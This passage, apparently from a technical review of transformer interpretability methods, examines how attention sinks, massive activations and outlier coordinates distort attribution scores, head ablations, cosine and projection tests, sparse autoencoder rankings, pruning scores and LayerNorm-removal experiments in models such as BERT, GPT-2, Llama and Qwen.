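Suppose three tokens contribute 5, −4 and 2 along a single coordinate, so the output is 3. Measured by length, their shares are 45%, 36% and 18%. ALTI gives them 33%, 0% and 67%. It correctly assigns zero to the −4, which points away from the output, but it ranks the 2 above the 5 because the 5 overshoots the output. ALTI's score therefore doesn't measure how much a token supplied, and a contribution in the same direction as the output but exactly twice as long would score zero.

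ALTI still did well in practice. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of BERT's predicted class fell. On short film reviews, the average drop was 0.134 when they ranked words by length, 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.317 for ALTI. ALTI with ordinary Euclidean distance reached 0.300, so most of the gain came from using a distance at all, not from the choice of distance. Deleting words also produces unnatural text, so the drops don't come only from losing the information in those words.

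*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which explains why a pre-norm model such as GPT-2 chose one word over another, something ALTI can't do. The method projects each token's contribution at each layer onto the difference between two logits, then uses ALTI to assign the result to the input tokens.

These models apply normalization before the heads, so each source token has its own scale. ALTI-Logit treats that scale as a constant taken from the run. Unlike BERT's shared scale, these scales don't cancel when an analyst compares source tokens. In the earlier example of a massive activation, the sink's scale was about 16 and an ordinary token's was about 1. Failing to divide by the scale would make the sink's contribution look about 16 times too large.

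The published formula also multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding without applying the final normalization. As with direct logit attribution, this omission can distort averages over positions, but it doesn't change the ranking at a single position if the unembedding includes the final gain.

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit's rankings of input tokens with linguistic evidence, such as the subject that determines a verb's form. A score of 1 means the evidence always ranked first. In GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored 1.0 on indirect-object prompts and 0.949 on subject-verb agreement across a distracting noun, while gradient size scored 0.86 and 0.617. The researchers say their methods consistently align better with the evidence than the alternatives do, but there are exceptions. For choosing "also" over "ever" after "Even Danielle", ALTI-Logit scored 0.417, below both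 random ranking (0.599) and gradient size (0.785). Matching linguistic evidence is also an indirect test of the method, because a model could use other cues.

The logit projection helped most with word alignment in translation, the task of matching each translated word to its source word. In a German-English model, the error rate was 48.6% with attention weights, 41.4% with vector lengths and 26.0% with logit contributions. In a larger multilingual model, it was 96.4% with attention weights and 27.3% with logit contributions.

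### Dormant heads

Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, typically because a sink takes nearly all its attention, though the same head can be active on other inputs. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters in which each character usually depended on the one before. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was instead a copy of the one before the trigger. The model's single head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else.

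In Llama 2 7B, head 25 in layer 16 is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Zeroing a dormant head should leave the loss unchanged. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that Guo and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the source of the text.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues extended the test to whole groups of heads in 14 Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models. For each input, they scored every head, zeroed those past a threshold, and checked accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They compared 12 scores, including average attention to the first token and the average length of the head's output relative to other heads in its layer. They could zero 4.61% of heads on average when selecting by first-token attention while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. They could zero 12.18%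 when using the best of the other scores for each model.

That comparison favours the new scores because it picks the best of 11 for each model using the same exam. A fairer comparison uses relative output length alone. In the three models for which the paper tabulates it separately, this score allowed 8.60% of heads to be zeroed, compared with 2.64% for first-token attention. Both percentages are smaller than in the first comparison.

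The two approaches also pick out mostly different heads. When each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, first-token attention also flagged fewer than 19% of those flagged by value length or output length, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Most heads in Llama models have a sink, so an especially strong one is weak evidence of which heads write least.

First-token attention did particularly badly in OLMo 2, partly because the model often uses a second sink later in the text. In the instruction-tuned model, it identified only 1.46% of heads as removable, compared with 19.54% for relative output length. Its threshold also depends on prompt length. To flag 15% of this model's heads, the threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU, whose prompts run to about 3,000 tokens, and 0.265 on PIQA, whose prompts are much shorter. At 0.077, the method selects heads that send more than 90%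 of their attention elsewhere. The threshold for relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 across three tests.

Relative length also suits OLMo 2 because, with output normalization, a head's size compared with its neighbours matters more than its absolute size.

The set of removable heads changes with the input, so the results don't mean that 12% of the heads could be permanently deleted. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single forward passes on multiple-choice questions, and they warn that wrongly removing one head could derail a long generated answer. Averaging over positions can also hide a brief but important contribution. If a head's output has length 0.1 at 99 positions and 5 at the last one, its average is only 0.149. An analyst could easily classify this head as inactive even though it contributes strongly at the last position.

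### Hiding the sink

Analysts sometimes remove the sink's column from an attention map and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This makes the map easier to read but hides whether the head was switched off. Suppose a head gives the sink 0.97, "cat" 0.02 and "sat" 0.01 at one position, and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 at another. After rescaling, both rows show 67% for "cat" and 33% for "sat". If the two words' values are the same at both positions, their combined contribution is 30 times larger at the second position.

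*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, also warns against drawing conclusions only from attention between words if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. In the no-op account, attention to special tokens does matter, because it determines how much the head writes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise describe sinks as a way to modulate the outputs of heads.

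Leaving out the sink is safer for some questions than for others. Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's special tokens when they tested which word each head attended to most, and they report that this changed most heads' accuracy little. The head for direct objects found the right verb 86.8% of the time. But they scored it only on words that had that relation, so the result doesn't show what the head does on other words.

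Removing only the first column can also leave other sinks in the map. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sink tends to be the second token. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* that fine-tuning Llama models on speech and video created sinks at prompt words and at the markers around audio and video segments. In the middle layers, these tokens' vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's, so comparing the direction of every token's vector with the first token's is a quick way to look for other sinks.

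### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues showed that in several large models a few patches, often in plain areas of background, have much longer vectors than the rest and receive heavy attention. These patches make the others look dim in an attention map. If one patch of sky gets 60% of the attention and a patch on a bird gets 2%, a map scaled to its brightest point shows the bird at about 3% brightness.

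To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The registers take over the role of the unusual patches, and the maps become much cleaner. Guo and colleagues point out that the added token still behaves as a sink. If an analyst plots only the attention to image patches and rescales it, the plot leaves out the sink, so a clean map may come from a head that attended mostly to a register.

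Sinks in vision models may also carry content. Darcet and colleagues found that the unusual patches held information about the whole image, so an analyst shouldn't assume their value vectors are negligible.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it reports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Where the head attends, including how much goes to the sink | How much each token supplies |
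| Weight times value length | The size of each token's contribution | Direction, and cancellation between tokens |
| Length of the head's output | How much the head writes at a position | Which tokens it came from |
| Block decomposition, including ALTI | How other tokens compare with the residual | Effects of a changed normalization scale |
| Projection onto a logit difference | Each token's direct push towards one answer | How later layers respond |
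| Zeroing a value vector and rerunning the model | The total effect of what the head takes from a token | Effects that self-repair hides |

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector is a good default for mapping a single head, since it needs only one forward pass and gives a low score to a sink that adds little to the head's output. Showing the sink's weight and the length of the head's output beside each row also reveals where the head was inactive. Length is only a rough guide to importance, because a short vector can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

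Showing that a head *uses* a token requires an intervention. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, a score that accounts for the whole block rather than the attention weights alone. Zeroing a token's value while keeping the attention weights fixed removes only that token's contribution to the head's output. Deleting the token from the head's attention is a worse test, especially for a sink, because it also increases the weights on all the other tokens.

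## Ranking by size and comparing directions

Researchers judge the importance of heads by the length of their output, and that of tokens, coordinates and learned features by their size. They also compare vectors by cosine, projection or share of variance. These comparisons multiply coordinates together, so a coordinate 1,000 times larger than the rest can count a million times as much.

### When size measures something else

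Ranking residual streams by length puts (70, 10) far above (7, 1), even though every pre-norm block computes the same output from both.

Activation lengths also differ between layers. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a set of sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few learned directions called features. The activations at each layer and site were divided by a constant before training, because their raw lengths vary over several orders of magnitude. A list of the 100 largest activations in a whole model would mostly come from the layers with the longest residual stream vectors. Dividing by each layer's typical length fixes this, and at least one published difference between layers shrank when its author did so. Comparing raw sizes between models can also mislead, since Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations grow with model size within the Pythia,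 Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

When one coordinate is very large, the vector's length can also barely change when the others do. In the earlier stream, with one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 at 1, doubling the 4,095 smaller coordinates lengthens the vector by only 0.6%.

The ablations of massive activations showed that a model can depend on a large value that carries almost no information about the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same for the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this component accounts for 99.9% of the variance. Replacing every token's value along it with the average raised the model's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. Simple classifiers trained on the activations for four text tasks had an average accuracy of 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3%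 without the first component, and 38.7% with that component alone, which is not far above guessing.

### The case for norms

Some researchers deliberately use length as evidence. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) scores each input token by multiplying the length of its input embedding by the logit that the model's output layer gives the predicted class when applied to that token's final vector. Earlier work had linked embedding length to how informative a word is, since rarer words tend to have longer embeddings.

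To test the scores, they removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. The table gives the average fall over different proportions of removed tokens, so higher is better:

| Model and task | Random order | Length alone | Logit alone | Product | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.256 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.236 |
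| Llama 2 7B, entailment | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 | 0.448 |
| Llama 2 7B, question answering | 0.284 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.353 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.245 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| BERT, entailment | 0.361 | 0.393 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.466 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.364 |

Ranking by length alone beats a random order on all three tasks in BERT but on only one in Llama 2, where multiplying the logit by length doesn't help. The method does worse in a reverse test that keeps only the top-ranked tokens. On entailment in Llama 2, confidence fell by 0.432 with the tokens the method chose and by 0.404 with random ones. Abbasi and colleagues explain that the method finds tokens that matter in context and may not suffice alone.

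They don't report excluding sink tokens. This hardly matters for the length term, because it comes from the embeddings, which are the same wherever a word appears and come before any layer has produced a massive activation. But because the length term comes from the embeddings, the results don't support ranking tokens by the size of their vectors in later layers.

*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) proposes the length of each token's vector after layer 8 of BERT as a low-compute measure of the token's importance, and applies it to 732 sentences. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the three highest values belong to "prime" (21.98), "minister" (21.41) and "Canada" (21.40), but "of" is next at 21.38.

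The values are so close because BERT is post-norm, so LayerNorm has just rescaled each of these vectors to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, before applying its learned gain and bias. The remaining differences come from how each vector lines up with the gain and bias, and the original size is lost.

The ranking isn't stable either. A second table gives layer 8 values for the same sentence, and there "of" (20.89) ranks above "prime" (20.42) and "minister" (20.36). The question mark's value is 10.9 in one table and 19.8 in the other. The paper also attributes 76% of the change between two sentences to high-activation tokens, but only in an illustrative example that begins with "Suppose". Ghosh and colleagues left BERT's special tokens in and didn't test whether removing high-ranked tokens changes the model's output.

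Ranking tokens by vector length is also less likely to mislead in BERT than in a model such as Llama 2 7B, where the first token would usually rank highest in the middle layers, whatever it was. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found no tokens with exceptionally long vectors in BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa, and suggests that they arise when attention cannot use later tokens.

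Attention sinks can also distort deletion tests, which remove tokens to see how much they matter. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), removing the tokens ranked highest by attention makes the model collapse, because those tokens include the sinks. A score that ranks sinks low avoids this, but removing the *lowest*-ranked tokens then damages Qwen3-8B early, because they include several of its sinks. A test of which words matter should leave the sinks in place.

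### Cosines and outlier coordinates

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it ignores length and compares only direction. It doesn't ignore outlier coordinates. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of

$$\frac{100\times100 + 1\times0 + 0\times1}{\sqrt{10001}\,\sqrt{10001}} = \frac{10000}{10001} \approx 0.9999$$

An outlier coordinate can make different vectors look similar. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Outliers can also hide a similarity. The vectors (100, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 100, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.0002, although their last two coordinates are identical. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that as a large value grows, the cosine approaches 1 if the two vectors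 have it in the same coordinate and 0 if they have it in different ones.

RMSNorm with gain 1 doesn't change the cosine, because it keeps each vector's direction. The learned gain can change it a lot. With a gain of (0.01, 1, 1), the first pair becomes (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.5. An analyst who wants to know how similar two tokens are as inputs to the next block should therefore apply that block's gain first.

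Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominate cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these were often not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. They recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

The effect of standardizing on a similarity ranking depends on the text as well as the model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked noun compounds by cosine before and after standardizing. For Llama 2, the two rankings correlated at 0.96 when the compounds appeared in natural English sentences, but at only 0.65 in neutral ones.

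Concept directions can also have high cosines because they share a signal that isn't specific to any one concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for six concepts as differences between average activations. Together, the directions looked almost one-dimensional because they all contained a signal that the prompt had been modified. Classifiers trained to detect each concept in Qwen3-235B found nearly perpendicular directions, with no cosine above 0.15. Removing outlier coordinates wouldn't necessarily remove such a shared signal.

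### A random baseline that stops working

Any two directions overlap a little by chance, so a projection can only be interpreted by comparing it with a baseline. If all directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are equally likely, a random unit vector's projection onto a three-dimensional subspace typically has a length of about $\sqrt{3/4096}$, or 0.027, where 1 would mean that the vector lies entirely inside the subspace. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so this baseline is too easy to beat. A covariance-matched baseline accounts for the unevenness by drawing random directions with the same variances and correlations as the model's activations.

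Reblitz-Richardson used such a baseline to ask whether a model's refusal direction lies in a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions computed from moral text. The baseline was useful for OLMo-3 but broke down for Qwen2.5-7B and became unreliable for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measurement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the largest coordinate | 59% | 32% | 1.4% |
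| Projection of random directions, 95th percentile | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Participation ratio, raw | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| Participation ratio, standardized | 39 | 89 | 94 |

In Qwen, coordinate 458 dominates the covariance, so nearly every random direction points along the outliers. The moral directions also contain the outliers, so the random directions lie almost inside the subspace they span. A real direction would have to project above 0.92 to stand out, and a reader could mistake a low result for evidence that refusal has nothing to do with morality.

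Llama's 0.36 leaves far more room above it, so the projection test there is weaker but not useless. Llama's problem is clearer in cosines. The 95th percentile for pairs of random directions was 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen. In Qwen, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine of 0.90, which is high but still below that random baseline.

### How a 59% share gives a ratio of 1.0

The participation ratio estimates how many directions carry the variance. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the formula is

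$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Qwen's figures seem to conflict. If coordinate 458 varied independently of the others and held 59% of the variance, with the rest spread over many directions, the ratio would be about $1/0.59^2 = 2.9$. A ratio that rounds to 1.0 requires one direction to hold at least 97.5% of the variance.

Several outlier coordinates probably vary together. Suppose two coordinates hold 60% and 40% of the variance. If they are independent, the ratio is $1/(0.36+0.16) = 1.9$. If they always rise and fall together, all the variance lies along one direction that combines the two, and the ratio is 1, although neither coordinate holds more than 60%. Reblitz-Richardson writes that one dimension carries essentially all the variance in Qwen and Llama. Given the 59% and 32%, this can be true of a direction but not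 of a single coordinate.

Sinks would produce this pattern, because the massive coordinates are all large at a sink and ordinary elsewhere. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are all more than 15 standard deviations from the mean at the first position. Delisle and Tan found 99.9% for Qwen's first component, which also implies a ratio of 1.0. For Llama they found 97%, which implies about 1.1 instead of 1.5, so the two samples probably contained different mixes of tokens.

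A single token is enough to do this. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on the leading direction's share of the total squared size of a text's activations:

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

$M$ is the first token's squared length, $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely those other tokens line up with the first. If the first of 100 tokens is 100 times as long as each of the others, the leading direction holds at least 10,000/10,099, or about 99%, of the total squared length, even when $\alpha$ is 0.

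They confirmed the mechanism in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and a related measure of spread no longer dropped from about 0.5 to 0.02. They interpret the usual drop as a phase in which the model compresses its representations. But the bound holds however the other 99 tokens are arranged, so the drop alone can't show that the model compresses what those tokens represent.

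The effect is weaker in longer texts. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component explained 88% of the variance in chunks of 128 tokens and 33% in chunks of 2,049.

### The outlier depends on the position

A variance share measured over one set of tokens may not apply to another. Llama's outlier, coordinate 788, had not contaminated measurements at the token just before the reply, where the model's decision to refuse can be read, though Reblitz-Richardson had worried that it had. The random baseline at that token was 0.148, and standardizing lowered it only to 0.114.

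The paper's description of the outlier as belonging to "content positions", the tokens of the request itself, is too broad. At the last content token, the paper reports raw participation ratios of 42 for Qwen and 97 for Llama, far above the collapsed ratios of 1.0 and 1.5. The sample with the collapsed ratios probably included sink tokens.

The projection test can also fail without an outlier coordinate. At OLMo-3's decision token, the largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, but the participation ratio is only 14.7. With so few effective dimensions, random directions overlap heavily with any three-dimensional subspace. The 95th percentile of the random baseline was 0.557, and standardizing lowered it only to 0.52. Moral directions that should have fallen inside the subspace projected at 0.40 to 0.47, below both thresholds.

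If a known positive scores below the baseline, the test probably can't detect anything at that position. This check is a better guide than the participation ratio alone. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the participation ratio at the decision token was only 9.4, but the known positives still scored 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48.

### Excluding tokens, standardizing or projecting out

Excluding sink tokens is the least invasive remedy, since it leaves every remaining vector unchanged. But dropping the first position isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share of the variance with and without it:

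| Model | All tokens | First position dropped | Special tokens dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Llama can pass or fail depending on whether the tokenizer adds its usual start token. Lists of likely sinks can also miss some. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 2 70B at number tokens such as "0" and "2".

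A filter based on length catches sinks wherever they occur. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) drops the start token and then every token whose squared length exceeds 20 times the layer's median, or about 4.5 times the median length. It reports that the gap between these long tokens and the rest is wide enough for the exact threshold not to matter. Delisle and Tan found the same in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, where cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed 0.8% of tokens and cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. In layer 30, however, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and left the share at 75%, while the lower two reduced it to 8%.

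Standardizing keeps all the tokens and gives every coordinate the same variance. The few correlated outliers then account for only a small share of the total variance across Qwen's 3,584 coordinates, so its participation ratio rises from 1.0 to 39. But a coordinate containing only faint noise now counts as much as one the model uses heavily. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that standardizing can remove real differences in variance along with the misleading ones.

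The choice of tokens used to compute the standard deviations also matters. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at one sink and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at 99 other tokens. Over all 100, its standard deviation is about 99.5. Dividing by that shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.01, which leaves the coordinate close to 0 at the 99 tokens the analyst probably cares about. It is therefore better to exclude the sinks before computing the standard deviations, as Reblitz-Richardson does.

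Projecting out removes chosen coordinates entirely, such as those that each have more than 5% of the variance, and leaves the others at their natural weights. But correlated outliers just under the threshold remain, and anything the model stores in the deleted coordinates is lost. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work by Macocco and colleagues in which outlier dimensions in the last layer push predictions towards frequent words. Deleting those dimensions would remove part of how the model predicts.

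The two repairs can give opposite answers. When Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal was closer to the moral subspace than control directions were, the results were:

| Repair | Refusal | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Projecting out | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Refusal's projection barely changes, but the controls change enough to reverse the verdict, so the result would look robust in a paper that reported only the refusal figure. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such a space has too few usable directions for either repair to settle the question, and recommends changing the prompt format or the token position. At the decision token in chat-formatted prompts, no coordinate exceeds 5% of the variance, so there is nothing to project out. It is also useful to repeat the test on a model without dominant outliers, such as OLMo-3, which gave the same verdict with raw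 and standardized activations.

For most comparisons, it makes sense to first filter out the sinks by length and then measure the largest variance share again. If a coordinate still dominates, it is worth standardizing as well, and then projecting out to check the result.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance it explains. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, an autoencoder can score very well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. When an autoencoder reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, the share it misses of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the share it misses of the total, where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the total variance.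 For Qwen this factor is about 890.

The outlier direction also distorts feature rankings. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they zeroed each one. They looked for the same features in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

This happens because an autoencoder can represent one direction in many ways. It can represent (10, 0, 0) as 10 times the feature (1, 0, 0), or as 8.33 times (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus 8.33 times (0.6, −0.8, 0). In the second case, the second coordinates cancel. Another training run may use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Removing one feature from either pair leaves 6.67 uncancelled in an unrelated coordinate, which damages the model and makes the feature look important. In four models, removing only the parts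 of the top features that lie outside the first component reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

The autoencoders in these tests kept the 64 most active features per token and had no penalty on activation size. Such a penalty favours the single aligned feature, because the split version needs a total activation of 16.7 instead of 10. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

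Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, it works about as well to exclude from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along the first component. When they tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five top-ranked features, this exclusion raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 4% in Qwen.

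Setting features to zero causes part of the problem. When each active feature instead received another positive value from its usual range, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any correction, but the figure for Pythia-1.4B was still only 27.5%.

Many developers leave sinks out of training. *Gemma Scope* excludes start, end and padding tokens. An autoencoder trained this way can do slightly better on ordinary text, but it may fail badly at sinks. Delisle and Tan trained one for GPT-2 without the longest vectors. With its reconstructions used at every token, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard autoencoder. An analyst who inserts such an autoencoder into a running model should keep the original activations at the sinks.

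### Pruning scores

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights, and one popular method, Wanda, ranks weights partly by activation size. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) gives its score as

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\lVert x_j\rVert_2$$

where $w_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert x_j\rVert_2$ is the length of the list of values that input $j$ takes over a sample of text. For each output, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

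A single sink can raise this score considerably. In the earlier example of a massive activation, RMSNorm gives the outlier coordinate a value of about 64 at the sink. If inputs are otherwise around 1, the L2 norm over 100 tokens is about 65 for the outlier coordinate and 10 for an ordinary one, so equal weights on the two coordinates get scores that differ by a factor of 6.5. With one sink in 2,048 tokens, the factor is only 1.7, so the length of the sample texts can change which weights are kept.

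Wanda preserves weights connected to large activations, which may be desirable. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* counts this as an advantage, and zeroing massive activations does ruin many models. But the paper doesn't test sink tokens separately, so it doesn't show whether Wanda protects these weights more than the model needs.

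## Testing a claim on a model without normalization

Researchers can change the model itself so that every normalization layer divides by a constant, instead of correcting measurements by freezing scales, filtering out sinks or standardizing coordinates. The layers are then linear and can be folded completely into the neighbouring weights. Direct logit attribution, whose error for heads in GPT-2 Small averaged about 49%, becomes exact, but the analyst is now studying a different model.

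### Replacing the scale with a constant

Heimersheim first did this to GPT-2 Small, fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues then extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They keep the gain, the bias and the mean subtraction, and change only the divisor:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}} + \beta$$

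where $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the layer's average standard deviation over many tokens. Switching every layer at once destabilizes the model, so they switch one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

1. The inputs to the MLP layers, from the first layer to the last.
2. The inputs to the queries and keys of each attention layer.
3. The inputs to the values.
4. The final normalization before the unembedding.

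GPT-2 has a single LayerNorm in front of each attention layer, so steps 2 and 3 split it in two. GPT-2 Small therefore needs 37 switches, three for each of its 12 layers and one at the end. The switches happen two or three training steps apart, from step 20 to step 104, and fine-tuning continues to step 300. The 300 training steps use about 157 million tokens, less than a third of what Heimersheim used.

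A token with a massive activation makes this difficult. Suppose a sink token has a scale of 15.7, as in the earlier example, and 99 other tokens have a scale of 1. The average is about 1.15. Dividing every vector by 1.15 makes the other tokens' vectors 13% shorter than the next block normally receives, and the sink's vector nearly 14 times as long.

Baroni and colleagues make two changes to get the method to work on the larger models. They update $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ as a running average instead of computing it in advance, which keeps it closer to the actual scales. They also add a loss that penalizes the squared difference between the first position's standard deviation and that of the other positions, measured at the final normalization. Training still sometimes fails, most often while they switch the value inputs.

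### The cost in accuracy and calibration

Baroni and colleagues measured the cost in cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the correct next token. They used a filtered sample of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text:

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Difference | Cost they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
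| GPT-2 Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

The reported increases in loss, from about 0.03 to 0.10, raise perplexity by roughly 3% to 10%. They are larger than the differences between the two fine-tuned models, so they must be measured against another baseline, probably the original model before fine-tuning. If so, most of the increase for GPT-2 Large comes from further training on web pages, and only about 0.009 comes from removing LayerNorm.

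The filter greatly affects the measured losses. It drops every sequence that contains a token missing from OpenWebText, such as a tab or a double line break, both of which are common in the Pile. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) also lists losses on unfiltered text. On that text, the difference in loss for GPT-2 Large grows from 0.009 to 0.127. For GPT-2 XL, the average loss is 2.47 with LayerNorm and 130.22 without it.

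Three of the 10,000 sequences cause nearly all of that increase, and the median loss is close to the original model's. In those three, the loss on a single token reaches 5 million. The large losses start at a form feed, a tab or a line break. A model with a final normalization can't make errors of this size, because the vector that reaches the unembedding has a bounded length, which bounds the logits. Without that layer, an unusual token can enlarge the residual stream and therefore the logits.

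Kanavalau and colleagues avoided these failures with a different procedure. They switch all the layers together, but gradually, using a single gate $g$ that falls from 1 to 0:

$$\beta + g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu)$$

They set the constant $c$ just before the gate starts to fall, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second learned gain. Their added loss pulls every token's final scale towards one fixed number, whereas the loss that Baroni and colleagues use makes the scales at different positions more alike but lets them all grow together. With all normalization removed this way, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered text. The fixed target is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the two procedures differ in other ways too.

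The missing final normalization may also explain why the altered models are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The first figure appears in print as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without a final normalization, training pushes the final vector to grow. If the correct token has probability $p$ and its logit leads the runner-up by $m$, then

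$$x\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L} \le -(1-p)\,m$$

so lengthening $x$ lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ whenever the model is already right. For example, with two tokens whose logits are 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127. Doubling the vector doubles the logits, which raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018. With a final RMSNorm, doubling the vector would change nothing.

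In small models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained without a final normalization, the logits grew rapidly, and the fixed-target loss largely stopped this. Baroni and colleagues suggest other causes for the overconfidence, including the loss of the confidence neurons and greater variation in the inputs to heads and MLP layers. A quick check would be to divide all the altered model's logits by a constant slightly above 1. If that restored calibration, the problem would mostly be the logits' overall scale.

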